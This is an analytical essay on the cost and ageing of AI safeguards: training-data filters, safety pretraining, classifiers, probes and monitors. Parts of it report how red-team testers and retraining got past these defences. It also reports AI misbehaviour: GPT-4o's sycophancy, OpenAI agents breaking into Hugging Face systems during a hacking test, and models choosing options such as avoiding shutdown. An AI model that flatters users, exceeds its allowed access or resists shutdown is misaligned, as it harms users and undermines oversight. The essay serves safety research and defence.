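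This holds only if old models disappear faster than new ones improve. Unlike old machines, which contribute a shrinking share of total output, old models can contribute a growing share of total harm because they are more dangerous than new ones. If use of old models halved only every five years, the average rate of harm would eventually halve only every five years too, even if the newest model's rate halved every year. Phelps's reassuring conclusion about the long run therefore doesn't apply when models are replaced slowly.

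There is also less reason to be patient about harm than about slow economic growth. An economy that modernises slowly loses some output but can become just as rich later. If someone uses an old model to cause a disaster during the transition, making models safer on average later doesn't undo the damage.

Economists also disagree about the long run. Boucekkine and colleagues get the opposite result from Phelps when progress comes from experience that firms gain by investing. In their model, embodied progress makes existing equipment obsolete, which lowers the return on investment and slows growth. Growth is fastest when all progress is disembodied. Similarly, if each new AI model wipes out the value of the previous one's safeguards, a developer could have less reason to pay for them and could gain less of the experience that leads to better ones. This is only an analogy, because the economic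 model concerns growth in output.

The evidence for embodiment in ordinary economies is mixed. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalls that his model with embodiment should have fitted the data much better than his earlier model without it, but didn't. Edward Denison, a leading researcher on the sources of growth, concluded that embodiment explained nothing. Solow was more encouraged by Edward Wolff's data on seven large countries from 1880 to 1979, which showed faster technical progress in countries that invested faster. He warned that the causation could run the other way, since rapid progress makes investment more profitable.

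According to *Vintage Capital Growth Theory* (2011), this line of research collapsed in the late 1960s, partly because of the dispute over embodiment and partly because its models had become so technical. It revived in the 1990s with new data and better mathematics. By then, Boucekkine and colleagues report, Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell had attributed about 60 percent of American productivity growth to embodied progress. The turnover calculation doesn't depend on who was right about embodiment, because it uses only the rate at which people leave old AI models and the rate at which total use grows.

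### Cars take decades

Cars show how slowly a built-in safeguard can spread. Electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skidding, first appeared on 1995 models, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). The United States has required it on new light vehicles since September 2011. The institute, an American research body that works with insurance data, estimates that the feature was standard or optional on 80 percent of registered vehicles by 2023. It expects that share to reach 95 percent in 2034, 39 years after the feature was introduced and 23 years after it became mandatory on new vehicles.

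The last part of this process follows the turnover formula fairly well. The share of vehicles without stability control should fall from 20 percent in 2023 to 5 percent in 2034, halving about every five and a half years. This half-life is nearly 50 times as long as one of six weeks. Total growth contributes very little, since HLDI assumes new registrations rise by only 0.7 percent a year.

A safety feature becomes common on the road only after it becomes common in new cars. Automatic emergency braking appeared on 2006 models. It was standard on 78 percent of 2023 vehicle series (a series is a make and model from one year), but only an estimated 28 percent of registered vehicles had it that year. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) expects that share to reach 51 percent in 2028 and 95 percent in 2045.

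A legal requirement has a limited effect on how fast a feature spreads, because it changes only new cars, many of which would have had the feature anyway. HLDI (2015) estimated that a requirement for 2016 models would bring some features to 95 percent of vehicles at most six years sooner than without one.

These forecasts depend on how long people keep their cars and how quickly manufacturers adopt a feature. HLDI calculates how quickly vehicles of each age disappear and applies those rates to future years. So far the forecasts seem to have been a little slow. IIHS, HLDI's sister institute, predicted in *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* that 24 percent of vehicles would have automatic braking in 2023, but the later estimate was 28 percent. In *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012), HLDI expected forward collision warning to become widespread only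 in 2049. By 2024 it expected 95 percent of vehicles to have front crash prevention, which includes such warnings, by 2044. Meanwhile, owners are keeping their cars longer. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council, up about 10 percent in ten years.

A safeguard that can be added to existing cars avoids most of this wait. Hyundai and Kia had sold cars that were easier to steal because they lacked electronic immobilisers. The companies later offered a software upgrade, which owners had to get installed. The trade publication CollisionWeek reported in August 2024 that HLDI had found lower theft rates for cars with the upgrade.

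### AI chips and a location check

The form of a safeguard also affects how fast it spreads among AI chips. A government might want chips to confirm their location so that it can detect smuggling. If existing chips have the necessary circuits, the manufacturer could add the check by updating the firmware, the basic software that controls a device, and operators could install the update on chips they already own. If the check needs new circuits, it can spread only as operators replace their chips.

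How long that takes depends on how long the old chips keep running. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes chips as the most expensive item in AI data centres and warns that short reinvestment cycles could create economic risks. A chip's accounting life, the period over which its owner spreads the purchase price in the accounts, doesn't determine when the owner will scrap it. Under the scrapping rule, a fully written-off chip can keep running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. A chip can also become unprofitable before it is fully written off.

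If the number of chips in use doubled every year and each chip stayed in service for three years, no unprotected chips would still be running three years after protected chips went on sale. If chips stayed in service for six years instead, unprotected chips would make up only about 11 percent of the total at that point, but 89 percent of the original unprotected chips would still be running. Someone who looked only at the share would see little difference between the two cases.

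The assumed growth is high, but recent investment makes it less far-fetched. Carpinelli and colleagues report that American spending on computers and related equipment grew at annualised rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. Such growth would quickly shrink the old chips' share without removing any of them. A smuggler would have good reason to look for those chips, just as someone planning misuse would look for an old model. If the check can be installed as a firmware update that operators can't refuse or reverse, most of the delay disappears.

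### How far AI models resemble machines

Machines spread slowly largely because somebody has to build and pay for each one, whereas a developer can copy a model's weights almost without limit. The chips that ran the old model can often run its successor, so in principle every customer could have the safer model on the day of its release. The delay comes mostly from customers who need to test the replacement or who prefer the old model, and a developer can shorten it by making the switch cheaper or easier.

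The provider of a hosted model also has more control over it than Hyundai had over its customers' cars. A filter on the provider's servers applies to everyone's next request, and customers don't have to install anything. The turnover formula then matters only until the filter starts working.

The provider can also choose when to retire the old model. If all customers left at the six-week half-life, retiring a model after 26 weeks would prevent only about 5 percent of its lifetime use. If a tenth of the initial use would otherwise stay constant until week 56, retiring it then would prevent about a quarter. Early retirement therefore helps most when a model has loyal customers, which is also when the provider loses the most revenue and goodwill. Notice periods limit how quickly a provider can act, as do rules that delay the release of successors.

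None of this control extends to open-weight models. Most of their users will probably switch when a better model appears, but someone who keeps a model because it lacks a safeguard has no such reason to switch.

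## What does a safeguard built in during training cost, and how much of it carries over?

A developer that relies on a built-in safeguard has to put it into every training run. The computing goes into one set of weights, but filters, datasets, written rules, tests and experience can help with the next model too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the computing that a data filter added to a training run. About 70 percent of it went into parts that a developer could reuse. That figure leaves out staff time and assumes that the same filter would work on the next model, which is harder to establish.

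### Removing dangerous text before pretraining

To filter training data, a developer has to decide what counts as dangerous, collect examples, and train a small model, called a classifier, to score how dangerous a text is. The developer then runs the classifier over the training data, removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold, and pretrains on the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that knew little about biological weapons. As a fairly harmless stand-in, they used the topics in WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology with both legitimate and dangerous uses. To reduce computation, they first checked documents against a list of 6,178 technical terms. About 92 percent passed and needed no further check. They ran the rest through a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed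 everything the word list had caught, about 8 percent of the documents.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. On biology questions that are hard to guess, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the strictly filtered one 35 percent, where guessing would give 25. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they scored 36 and 24 percent, so the filtered model did no better than chance. On four tests of general ability, the strictly filtered model averaged 55.5 percent, against 56.1 without the filter. A model with a milder filter in the last phase of training scored 57.9. Any general loss therefore seems small, though O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

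The filtered models resisted relearning the dangerous topics for up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about them, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training protections in the comparison. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. This matters even to a developer that doesn't release its weights, because a routine update shouldn't remove a safeguard.

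Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well once they had the right summary to read. A model with a search tool could find such material itself. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model may add little in those cases. Circuit breaking helped when the information was in the prompt, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

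The table shows where the filter's computing went.

| Step | Share of the filter's computing | Needed again for the next model? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting judgments from a larger model | 17% | No |
| Generating synthetic data with the larger model | 51% | No |
| Training the classifier | 2% | No |
| Filtering the main training text | 27% | Yes |
| Filtering the text for the last phase | 3% | Yes |

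The filter added 0.83 percent to the computing needed for training. Using it unchanged on another model of the same size would add about 0.25 percent, which is where the 70 percent carry-over comes from. The added percentage should be even lower for a larger model, because the computing needed for the filter depends on the amount of text, while that for training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of parameters.

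Counting operations understates the filter's cost, though. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) puts a full training run for a model of the same size at about 20,000 chip-hours, so the filter used about 14 percent as many chip-hours as a training run. The chips must have done little work for much of that time. Better engineering could fix this, but a developer that rents chips pays by the hour, however much work they do.

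Expert data can also cost a lot compared with computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, while a $476,000 contract covered all the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues didn't have to pay for WMDP because another team had already made it. Expert data like this carries over very well, even between organisations.

Anthropic, one of those organisations, used WMDP questions to test a filter that removes information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The model trained on filtered data scored 30.8 percent, against 33.7 percent for one trained on unfiltered data. Since guessing gives 25 percent, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed about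 42 percent by the same measure, although the two teams used different models and selections of questions. Anthropic's filter caused no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities.

A developer also can't judge a filter from its classifier alone. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was too expensive to run on all the training text, so they used a much smaller model. When they added the expensive classifier as a second check, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the synthetic documents they used to compare the classifiers were too unlike real training text. They could discover the problem only by pretraining models, so the cost of a filter includes trial runs as well as the classifier.

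A developer also loses whatever the model would have learned from the discarded text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) found that with enough computing power, models did best with no quality filter. He studied low-quality text rather than dangerous text, but safety filtering could also hurt performance more when a company has enough computing power to train on more text than is available. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing replacement documents from a larger pool. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text and saw no obvious harm, but their models were fairly small.

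### Teaching safety during pretraining

Filtering is less useful against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training text, while a model can become toxic or willing to help with harmful requests without learning such facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

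In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter model how to handle harmful material instead of just hiding it from the model. They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and used it to score the training text. They had another AI model rewrite harmful passages with explanations of the risks. From the worst passages, they produced conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and later turned these conversations into educational articles about why the request was wrong.

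The table shows how often attacks succeeded as each kind of text was added. Success rates were measured after each model was trained further on school maths problems, because even harmless training often weakens a model's safety.

| Pretraining text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten as explanation | 33.6% |
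| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

Removing all the unsafe text made the model less safe, probably because it never learned how to respond to such material. Maini and colleagues cut the share of attacks that succeeded to about 8 percent by also tagging harmful passages during pretraining and steering the model's answers away from the tag. When they introduced the tags only in post-training, about 30 percent of attacks succeeded. The steering takes extra computing whenever the model answers, so its cost grows with use.

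Image generators have a similar problem. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model trained only on images that a safety filter had passed still produced unsafe images in 15 percent of tests. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce image quality, but further training made the models less safe even when every new image was safe. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) attributes such failures to models' ability to combine harmless things they have learned into something harmful. It proposes inserting short reflections on safety throughout the pretraining text.

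Safety text takes a lot of computation to write, but developers can reuse it to train later models. Maini and colleagues' rewritten passages come to more than 100 billion tokens, which they published along with their classifier and other datasets. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to do the rewriting, so 100 billion tokens would have taken about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. Training their own model on that text once would take about 1.0 × 10²¹. Since only the training has to be repeated for a new model, roughly 60 percent of the computation carries over. For a larger model, training would make up more of the total. But if the safety text replaced other text, the developer would have done that training anyway.

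Tice and colleagues needed far less text for a different purpose. They generated documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and act safely, and made these about 1 percent of the pretraining text for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They then gave the model scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want, such as avoiding a shutdown. The model chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent without the new documents. On questions for which they had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. Filtering out most text about AI instead lowered the 45 percent rate only to 31 percent.

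Much of the difference remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the extra documents chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model after the same post-training. These were single multiple-choice questions, so the model might behave differently on a long task. The extra documents also lowered average performance on seven ability tests by up to 4 percentage points. The developer can reuse the documents to train the next model, but each new model may also lose some ability.

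The developer may not have to repeat the whole pretraining run to use these documents. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only in the last 10 percent of base-model training, which would take roughly 2,000 chip-hours instead of 20,000. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found better results from starting at the beginning or after the first 20 percent. It measured resistance to attacks after further training on maths, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Safety text added late may be enough to change a model's choices, while starting earlier makes the change harder to undo.

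### Post-training towards a written specification

According to *Beyond Safe Data*, most safety training still happens in post-training. A developer can start by writing a specification, which describes how the model should behave and when it should refuse. The developer then prepares requests that test each rule and answers that follow it, and trains the model to imitate those answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, people or another AI system score them against the rules, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

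The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers separated safety training from the rest of post-training. They trained one copy of the pretrained model for capability and another on data aimed at the principles the model should follow, then used both copies as teachers for the final model. The second copy, the safety teacher, is useful mainly for models built from the same pretraining run, but the principles, data and training software can be reused. The separation should also let the developers revise the safety teacher without repeating the capability training, although they would have to train the final model again.

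Post-training can take little computing. Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens to teach their models to answer as assistants, less than 1 percent of the number used in pretraining, including its last phase. They took the safety examples from other researchers' published collections. Maini and colleagues also took safety examples from two of these collections, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, for their smaller model. Neither team had to pay people to write the examples again, so post-training data can be reused for quite different models.

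Its effect may not carry over so easily. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model pretrained on examples of safe AI became slightly worse after post-training. They attribute this to a mismatch between the pretraining documents, which dealt with deception and power-seeking, and the post-training examples, which dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous requests. More surprisingly, a model pretrained on stories of misbehaving AI ended up safer than the ordinary model after both had the same post-training. A developer that changes its pretraining data therefore can't assume that its existing post-training will have the same effect.

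How much of a specification carries over depends mainly on how many hours of writing, labelling and testing it saves on the next model. Outsiders can't work that out from the amount of computing used. A company could estimate it by recording staff time on two successive models and separately counting the hours spent fixing rules that stopped working.

### Using last year's recipe on the next model

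A recipe is more valuable if it becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this on models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents to keep the harmless parts of each text.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was one seven-thousandth of what the filtered model had used when they removed individual tokens, and about one thirtieth when they removed whole documents. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Token filtering had little effect on other subjects, apart from a slight loss in biology, and made it easier to train the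 model to refuse medical questions.

This trend is encouraging for carry-over, but it may not continue. Rathi and Radford suggest that much larger models could learn dangerous skills from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from information in the prompt. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, raise the same concern about mislabelled text, because larger models learn more from each example. When Rathi and Radford added errors to their labels, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien predicts that aggressive filtering may work for a while but won't remain effective as models become more capable.

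A leading developer may also struggle to find a good enough labeller. Rathi and Radford used labels from AI models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company training the most capable model has no better model to label its data. It could use its previous model, but the capability gap between the labeller and the model being trained would be much smaller than in the experiment.

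If O'Brien and colleagues had to rebuild their filter for every model, its carry-over would fall from 70 percent to zero. The filter would still need only 0.83 percent as many operations as training, so having to rebuild it isn't reason enough to reject filtering. The staff time, trial runs and loss of model ability matter more. A trial at the scale of *Deep Ignorance* takes two training runs, one with the filter and one without, or about 40,000 chip-hours by Tice and colleagues' figure.

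Trials on small models are much cheaper, but those models are far less capable than commercial ones. Rathi and Radford call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues used models of about that size, and these weren't competitive even with others equally large. The experiments also compare models from a single project, trained with most other things held equal. When a company replaces a commercial model, it may change the training text, the design and the post-training together. If the new model is less safe in some respect, the company can't tell from these experiments which change was responsible.

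To find such regressions, a company needs to run the same tests on both models, so a test suite is worth keeping. But the tests need upkeep. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, so they removed questions that models could answer without real knowledge. New attacks can also expose weaknesses that an old test misses. When O'Brien and colleagues tried different attacks on Maini and colleagues' models, the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than the unfiltered ones, and they were also vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

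### When a built-in safeguard turns out to be wrong

The main objection to building safeguards in during training is that mistakes are expensive to correct. If a training-data filter misses an important category of dangerous text, the model has already learned from that text by the time anyone notices. Properly removing what it learned requires pretraining again, whereas a developer can correct a content filter added after release without changing the model.

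The usual reply is that a developer will soon train another model anyway and can correct the mistake then. Beam's developers are doing something similar. They removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text, and plan to add detection tailored to individual harms in future training. Since they have to train the next model regardless, the only extra work is improving the filter and running it.

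The strength of this reply depends on how often the company starts a new pretraining run, which may be much less often than it releases a model. Suppose it starts one every six months and needs four months from the start of pretraining to release. If it finds a gap in its filter one month into a run, it has to wait five months for the next run and another four for the resulting model. During those nine months it may release several models with the same gap. It could also abandon the current run and start again, but that becomes more expensive every week. The wait can be much shorter for safeguards applied in the last phase of pretraining or in post-training.

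A developer that reuses a filter also reuses its mistakes. If the filter's word list omits the name of a dangerous technique, every model trained with that list may learn about the technique, and tests based on the same list won't reveal the problem. The more models a developer expects to train with the filter, the more reason it has to pay for an independent check, because one correction can protect every later model.

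Removing too much knowledge during training is easier to correct than removing too little. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could train removed knowledge back into a finished model fairly efficiently. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable. In their largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token filtering as to undo a leading unlearning method. A developer unsure where to draw the line therefore has some reason to filter strictly at first, if it can accept temporarily losing useful knowledge.

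A newer method could let a developer change its decision about a whole subject after training, although the developer would still have to sort the text correctly beforehand. Training a separate filtered model for each combination of permitted subjects would be far too expensive, so Anthropic worked with the research company AE Studio on a model with removable parts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes how training on a dangerous subject changes only the part reserved for that subject, which the developer can then switch on or off for different users. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, hasn't used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

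## What does a safeguard added after training cost, and how does it age?

A safeguard added after training keeps costing money while people use the model, because another program has to check their requests and someone has to look into the alerts. In 2025, a filter that Anthropic developed against requests for help with weapons raised the computing needed to run a model by almost a quarter. Its 2026 successor adds far less, partly because it reads the internal computations of the model it protects, but this ties part of it to one model generation.

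### How added safeguards work

Most content filters rely on classifiers, small models like those that sort training data. An input classifier scores a customer's request. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop the answer partway. An exchange classifier scores the request and the answer together, which helps when an answer looks harmless on its own.

A monitor follows what a model does over a longer task. It is most useful for agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to work with little supervision. The monitor is often another AI model, and it can read the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting or answering), or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that gives each problem a priority and alerts the security team to those with the highest priority. The cost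 therefore includes people on call as well as computing.

Account limits apply to a customer rather than a single request. A company can treat a suspicious account more strictly without closing it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The flag is a safeguard added after training, but the model learned how to respond to it during training.

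Developers can update a model's weights frequently after release. In its first year, GPT-4o received five major updates in ChatGPT, about one every ten weeks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each involved new post-training. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, is much faster because it doesn't change the weights.

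### What Anthropic's classifiers cost to run

Anthropic builds its filter by writing a "constitution", a set of rules about what is and isn't harmful, and training classifiers on AI-written examples based on those rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first practical version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat product, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

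The practical version was tested less than its reputation suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, explains that an earlier prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers, but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing. The practical version was shown to match the prototype's robustness only on synthetic tests.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They paid testers to attack each one with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got fairly detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

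| Design | Computing, with the older design as 100 | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (the older design) | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

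The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the older filter's computing, not the model's. If the older filter still added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run a model, the newest one would add about 0.8 percent.

Most of the saving comes from not running a second model on every query. While a model processes text, it produces intermediate values called activations. A probe combines them into an estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful:

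*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe itself is almost free. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

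The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Many false alarms are acceptable because the probe only selects exchanges for further checking.

Cunningham and colleagues overstate the fall in refusals by comparing their 0.05 percent refusal rate with the earlier 0.38 percent. In their own table, the older design refused only 0.073 percent of real queries. The 0.38 percent also came from a sample of conversations, while the newer figures count queries. Some of the refused queries must have been harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals is below 0.05 percent.

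There is only weak evidence that the newest design is also the most robust. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 queries against it and two in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement over the older design, which had 13 in about 695,000, is more convincing. No tester in the paid programme got detailed answers to all eight questions from either two-stage design, but outside experts did so against the one without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

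### Cost per query and fixed cost

A filter's total cost has a fixed part and a part that grows with use. If *F* is the cost of development, *c* the extra cost of checking one query and *Q* the number of queries, then

total cost = *F* + *cQ*, and cost per query = *F*/*Q* + *c*.

For a typical built-in safeguard, *c* is close to zero, so nearly all the money is spent before the first customer uses the model. A filter's running cost stops when people stop using the model. The table uses the $12 million safeguard from the earlier example and assumes, hypothetically, that each query costs one cent to answer and each filter costs $2 million to develop.

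| Safeguard | Total cost for 5 billion queries | Total cost for 1 billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| Built in, $12 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Filter that adds 23.7% to running costs | $13.9 million | $4.4 million |
| Filter that adds 0.8% to running costs | $2.4 million | $2.1 million |

A short model life costs the developer much less with the expensive filter than with the built-in safeguard, because the filter's cost falls when there are fewer queries. More than 80 percent of the cheap filter's cost is fixed even at 5 billion queries, so carry-over matters almost as much for it as for a built-in safeguard. As filters become more efficient, the distinction between paying once and paying per query becomes less useful.

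Refusals also increase with the number of queries, and customers bear part of the loss. A filter that refuses 0.05 percent of queries would block 2.5 million out of 5 billion. Each additional million queries would bring another 500 refusals, so more use would not lower the average loss per query.

Monitoring an AI agent may cost considerably more than filtering chats. An agent can produce a long record of actions and reasoning for one request, and the monitor may have to read all of it. OpenAI monitors all work in which Astra uses tools for outside customers, looking for signs that the model is acting against the customers' wishes or exceeding its own limits. The company calls the computing cost "significant" but gives no figure.

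### Building and testing a filter

Anthropic has published more about how long it tests its classifiers than about how long it takes to build them. Testers spent roughly 1,736 hours attacking the newest design, which is about 43 working weeks for one person or a month for ten. The work before testing includes writing the rules, generating examples, training the classifiers and setting the threshold for refusal, and much of it can be reused.

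The newest filter's probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose version date is September 29, 2025. Cunningham and colleagues began a trial of the filter on real traffic on December 1, which suggests a delay of roughly nine weeks. If use of a model halved every six weeks, a safeguard with that delay would miss about 65 percent of the model's lifetime use.

The normal wait is probably shorter than those nine weeks. This was the design's first trial, and a company can keep an older filter running while it prepares a new one. A company also has the weights before release, so it can fit a probe in advance. The next model should take even less time because the developer can reuse the examples. Cunningham and colleagues trained their experimental probe on about a quarter of the examples they had collected for the other classifiers and found that using more didn't help.

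### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The delay can be much shorter when the fault is obvious and the developer already has a fix. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports 500 million active users worldwide.

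| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI started releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | OpenAI completed the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users had the previous version again, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

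The last row comes from statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which The Decoder (2025) reported. OpenAI made a first, partial fix about three days after the release began and a full one after about five. It took most of the first three days to notice the problem. Once it decided to act, it changed the system prompt within hours, but the rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. A model with a six-week half-life gets about 8 percent of its lifetime use in its first five days.

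OpenAI could move this fast because it had kept the earlier version of GPT-4o and didn't have to develop or test a new safeguard. Users had also seen the fault in ordinary conversations and complained. If a model occasionally gives someone useful help with a weapon, there may be no complaints, because that person has no reason to report it.

OpenAI might have avoided the delay. Some expert testers had said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. None of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

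After the rollback, OpenAI began adding a sycophancy test to its release process. The company can reuse such a test on many later models, so the episode's most lasting protection may be this pre-release check rather than the emergency fix.

### New controls after a break-in

Developers seem to rarely publish enough dates to show how long they took to add a new filter after a misuse was discovered. OpenAI came close to doing so after a break-in in July 2026, although its own agents, not a customer, were responsible. The agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability.

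OpenAI reports that it then introduced strict controls on training and testing. Soon afterwards it concluded that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities and added more controls, including monitoring of all internal work in which Astra models used tools. It paused work that didn't meet the new requirements, so adding safeguards late also delayed other projects. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than two months after the break-in, with a version of the internal monitor for outside customers.

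The delay depends on whether it is measured from the break-in or from the release. OpenAI took weeks to respond to the break-in, but Astra's customers had the monitor on release day. When a new model comes out every few weeks, a safeguard developed in response to one model's misbehaviour may be ready just as the next one is released.

### Graders trained on older models

Cunningham and colleagues compared filters on two Claude models. They argued that the change of model made little difference, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. But even a filter that reads only text may do worse on a new model if that model writes differently from the models whose answers the filter was trained on.

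*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for graders, which are AI models trained to decide which of two answers is better. Developers use graders to test models and to score answers during post-training. A monitor does a similar job when it judges another model's output.

Singh and colleagues collected answers to difficult maths problems from two groups of models. The older, weaker models had solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems, and the newer, stronger ones 42 to 50 percent. In each test, a grader saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. Because graders can favour whichever answer comes first, they showed each pair in both orders and counted only cases where the grader chose correctly both times.

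They trained three graders, with either 8 or 24 billion parameters, by three methods: imitating good judgments, learning from pairs of good and bad judgments, and combining the two. The table shows results for the largest grader, trained on pairs of judgments and tested on problems it hadn't seen.

| Training of the grader | Correct on older models' answers | Correct on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
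| No special training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on older models' answers | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Trained on newer models' answers | 66.3% | 69.7% |

Every grader trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across the nine combinations of grader and method. Part of that drop probably came from the newer answers being harder to judge rather than from ageing, because the untrained graders also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on them.

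Retraining gives a better measure because it lets us compare two graders on the same answers. Graders trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones by 0.3 to 7.6 points. In a second experiment, with multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, the gain was 1.3 to 4.4 points. An old grader loses some accuracy but remains far better than one with no special training.

Retraining from scratch also seems hard to avoid. Instead of training a new grader for about 2,800 steps, Singh and colleagues tried training the old one for about 1,000 more steps on newer answers. They say this nearly closed the gap for two of the three graders, but their full accuracy figures for unseen problems show that it recovered almost half the gain from retraining for one grader, about a sixth for another and none for the last.

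The retrained graders still judged older models' answers well, scoring from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than graders trained on older answers. A developer running several generations of models could therefore probably use one up-to-date grader for all of them.

A grader can lose more accuracy on new questions than on answers from new models. The largest grader in the table got 76.6 percent right on older models' answers to problems from its training and 68.6 percent on similar problems it hadn't seen. That drop was bigger than the one it showed when moving from older models' answers to newer models' answers. By analogy, a filter might lose more accuracy when people invent a new kind of misuse than when the developer replaces the model.

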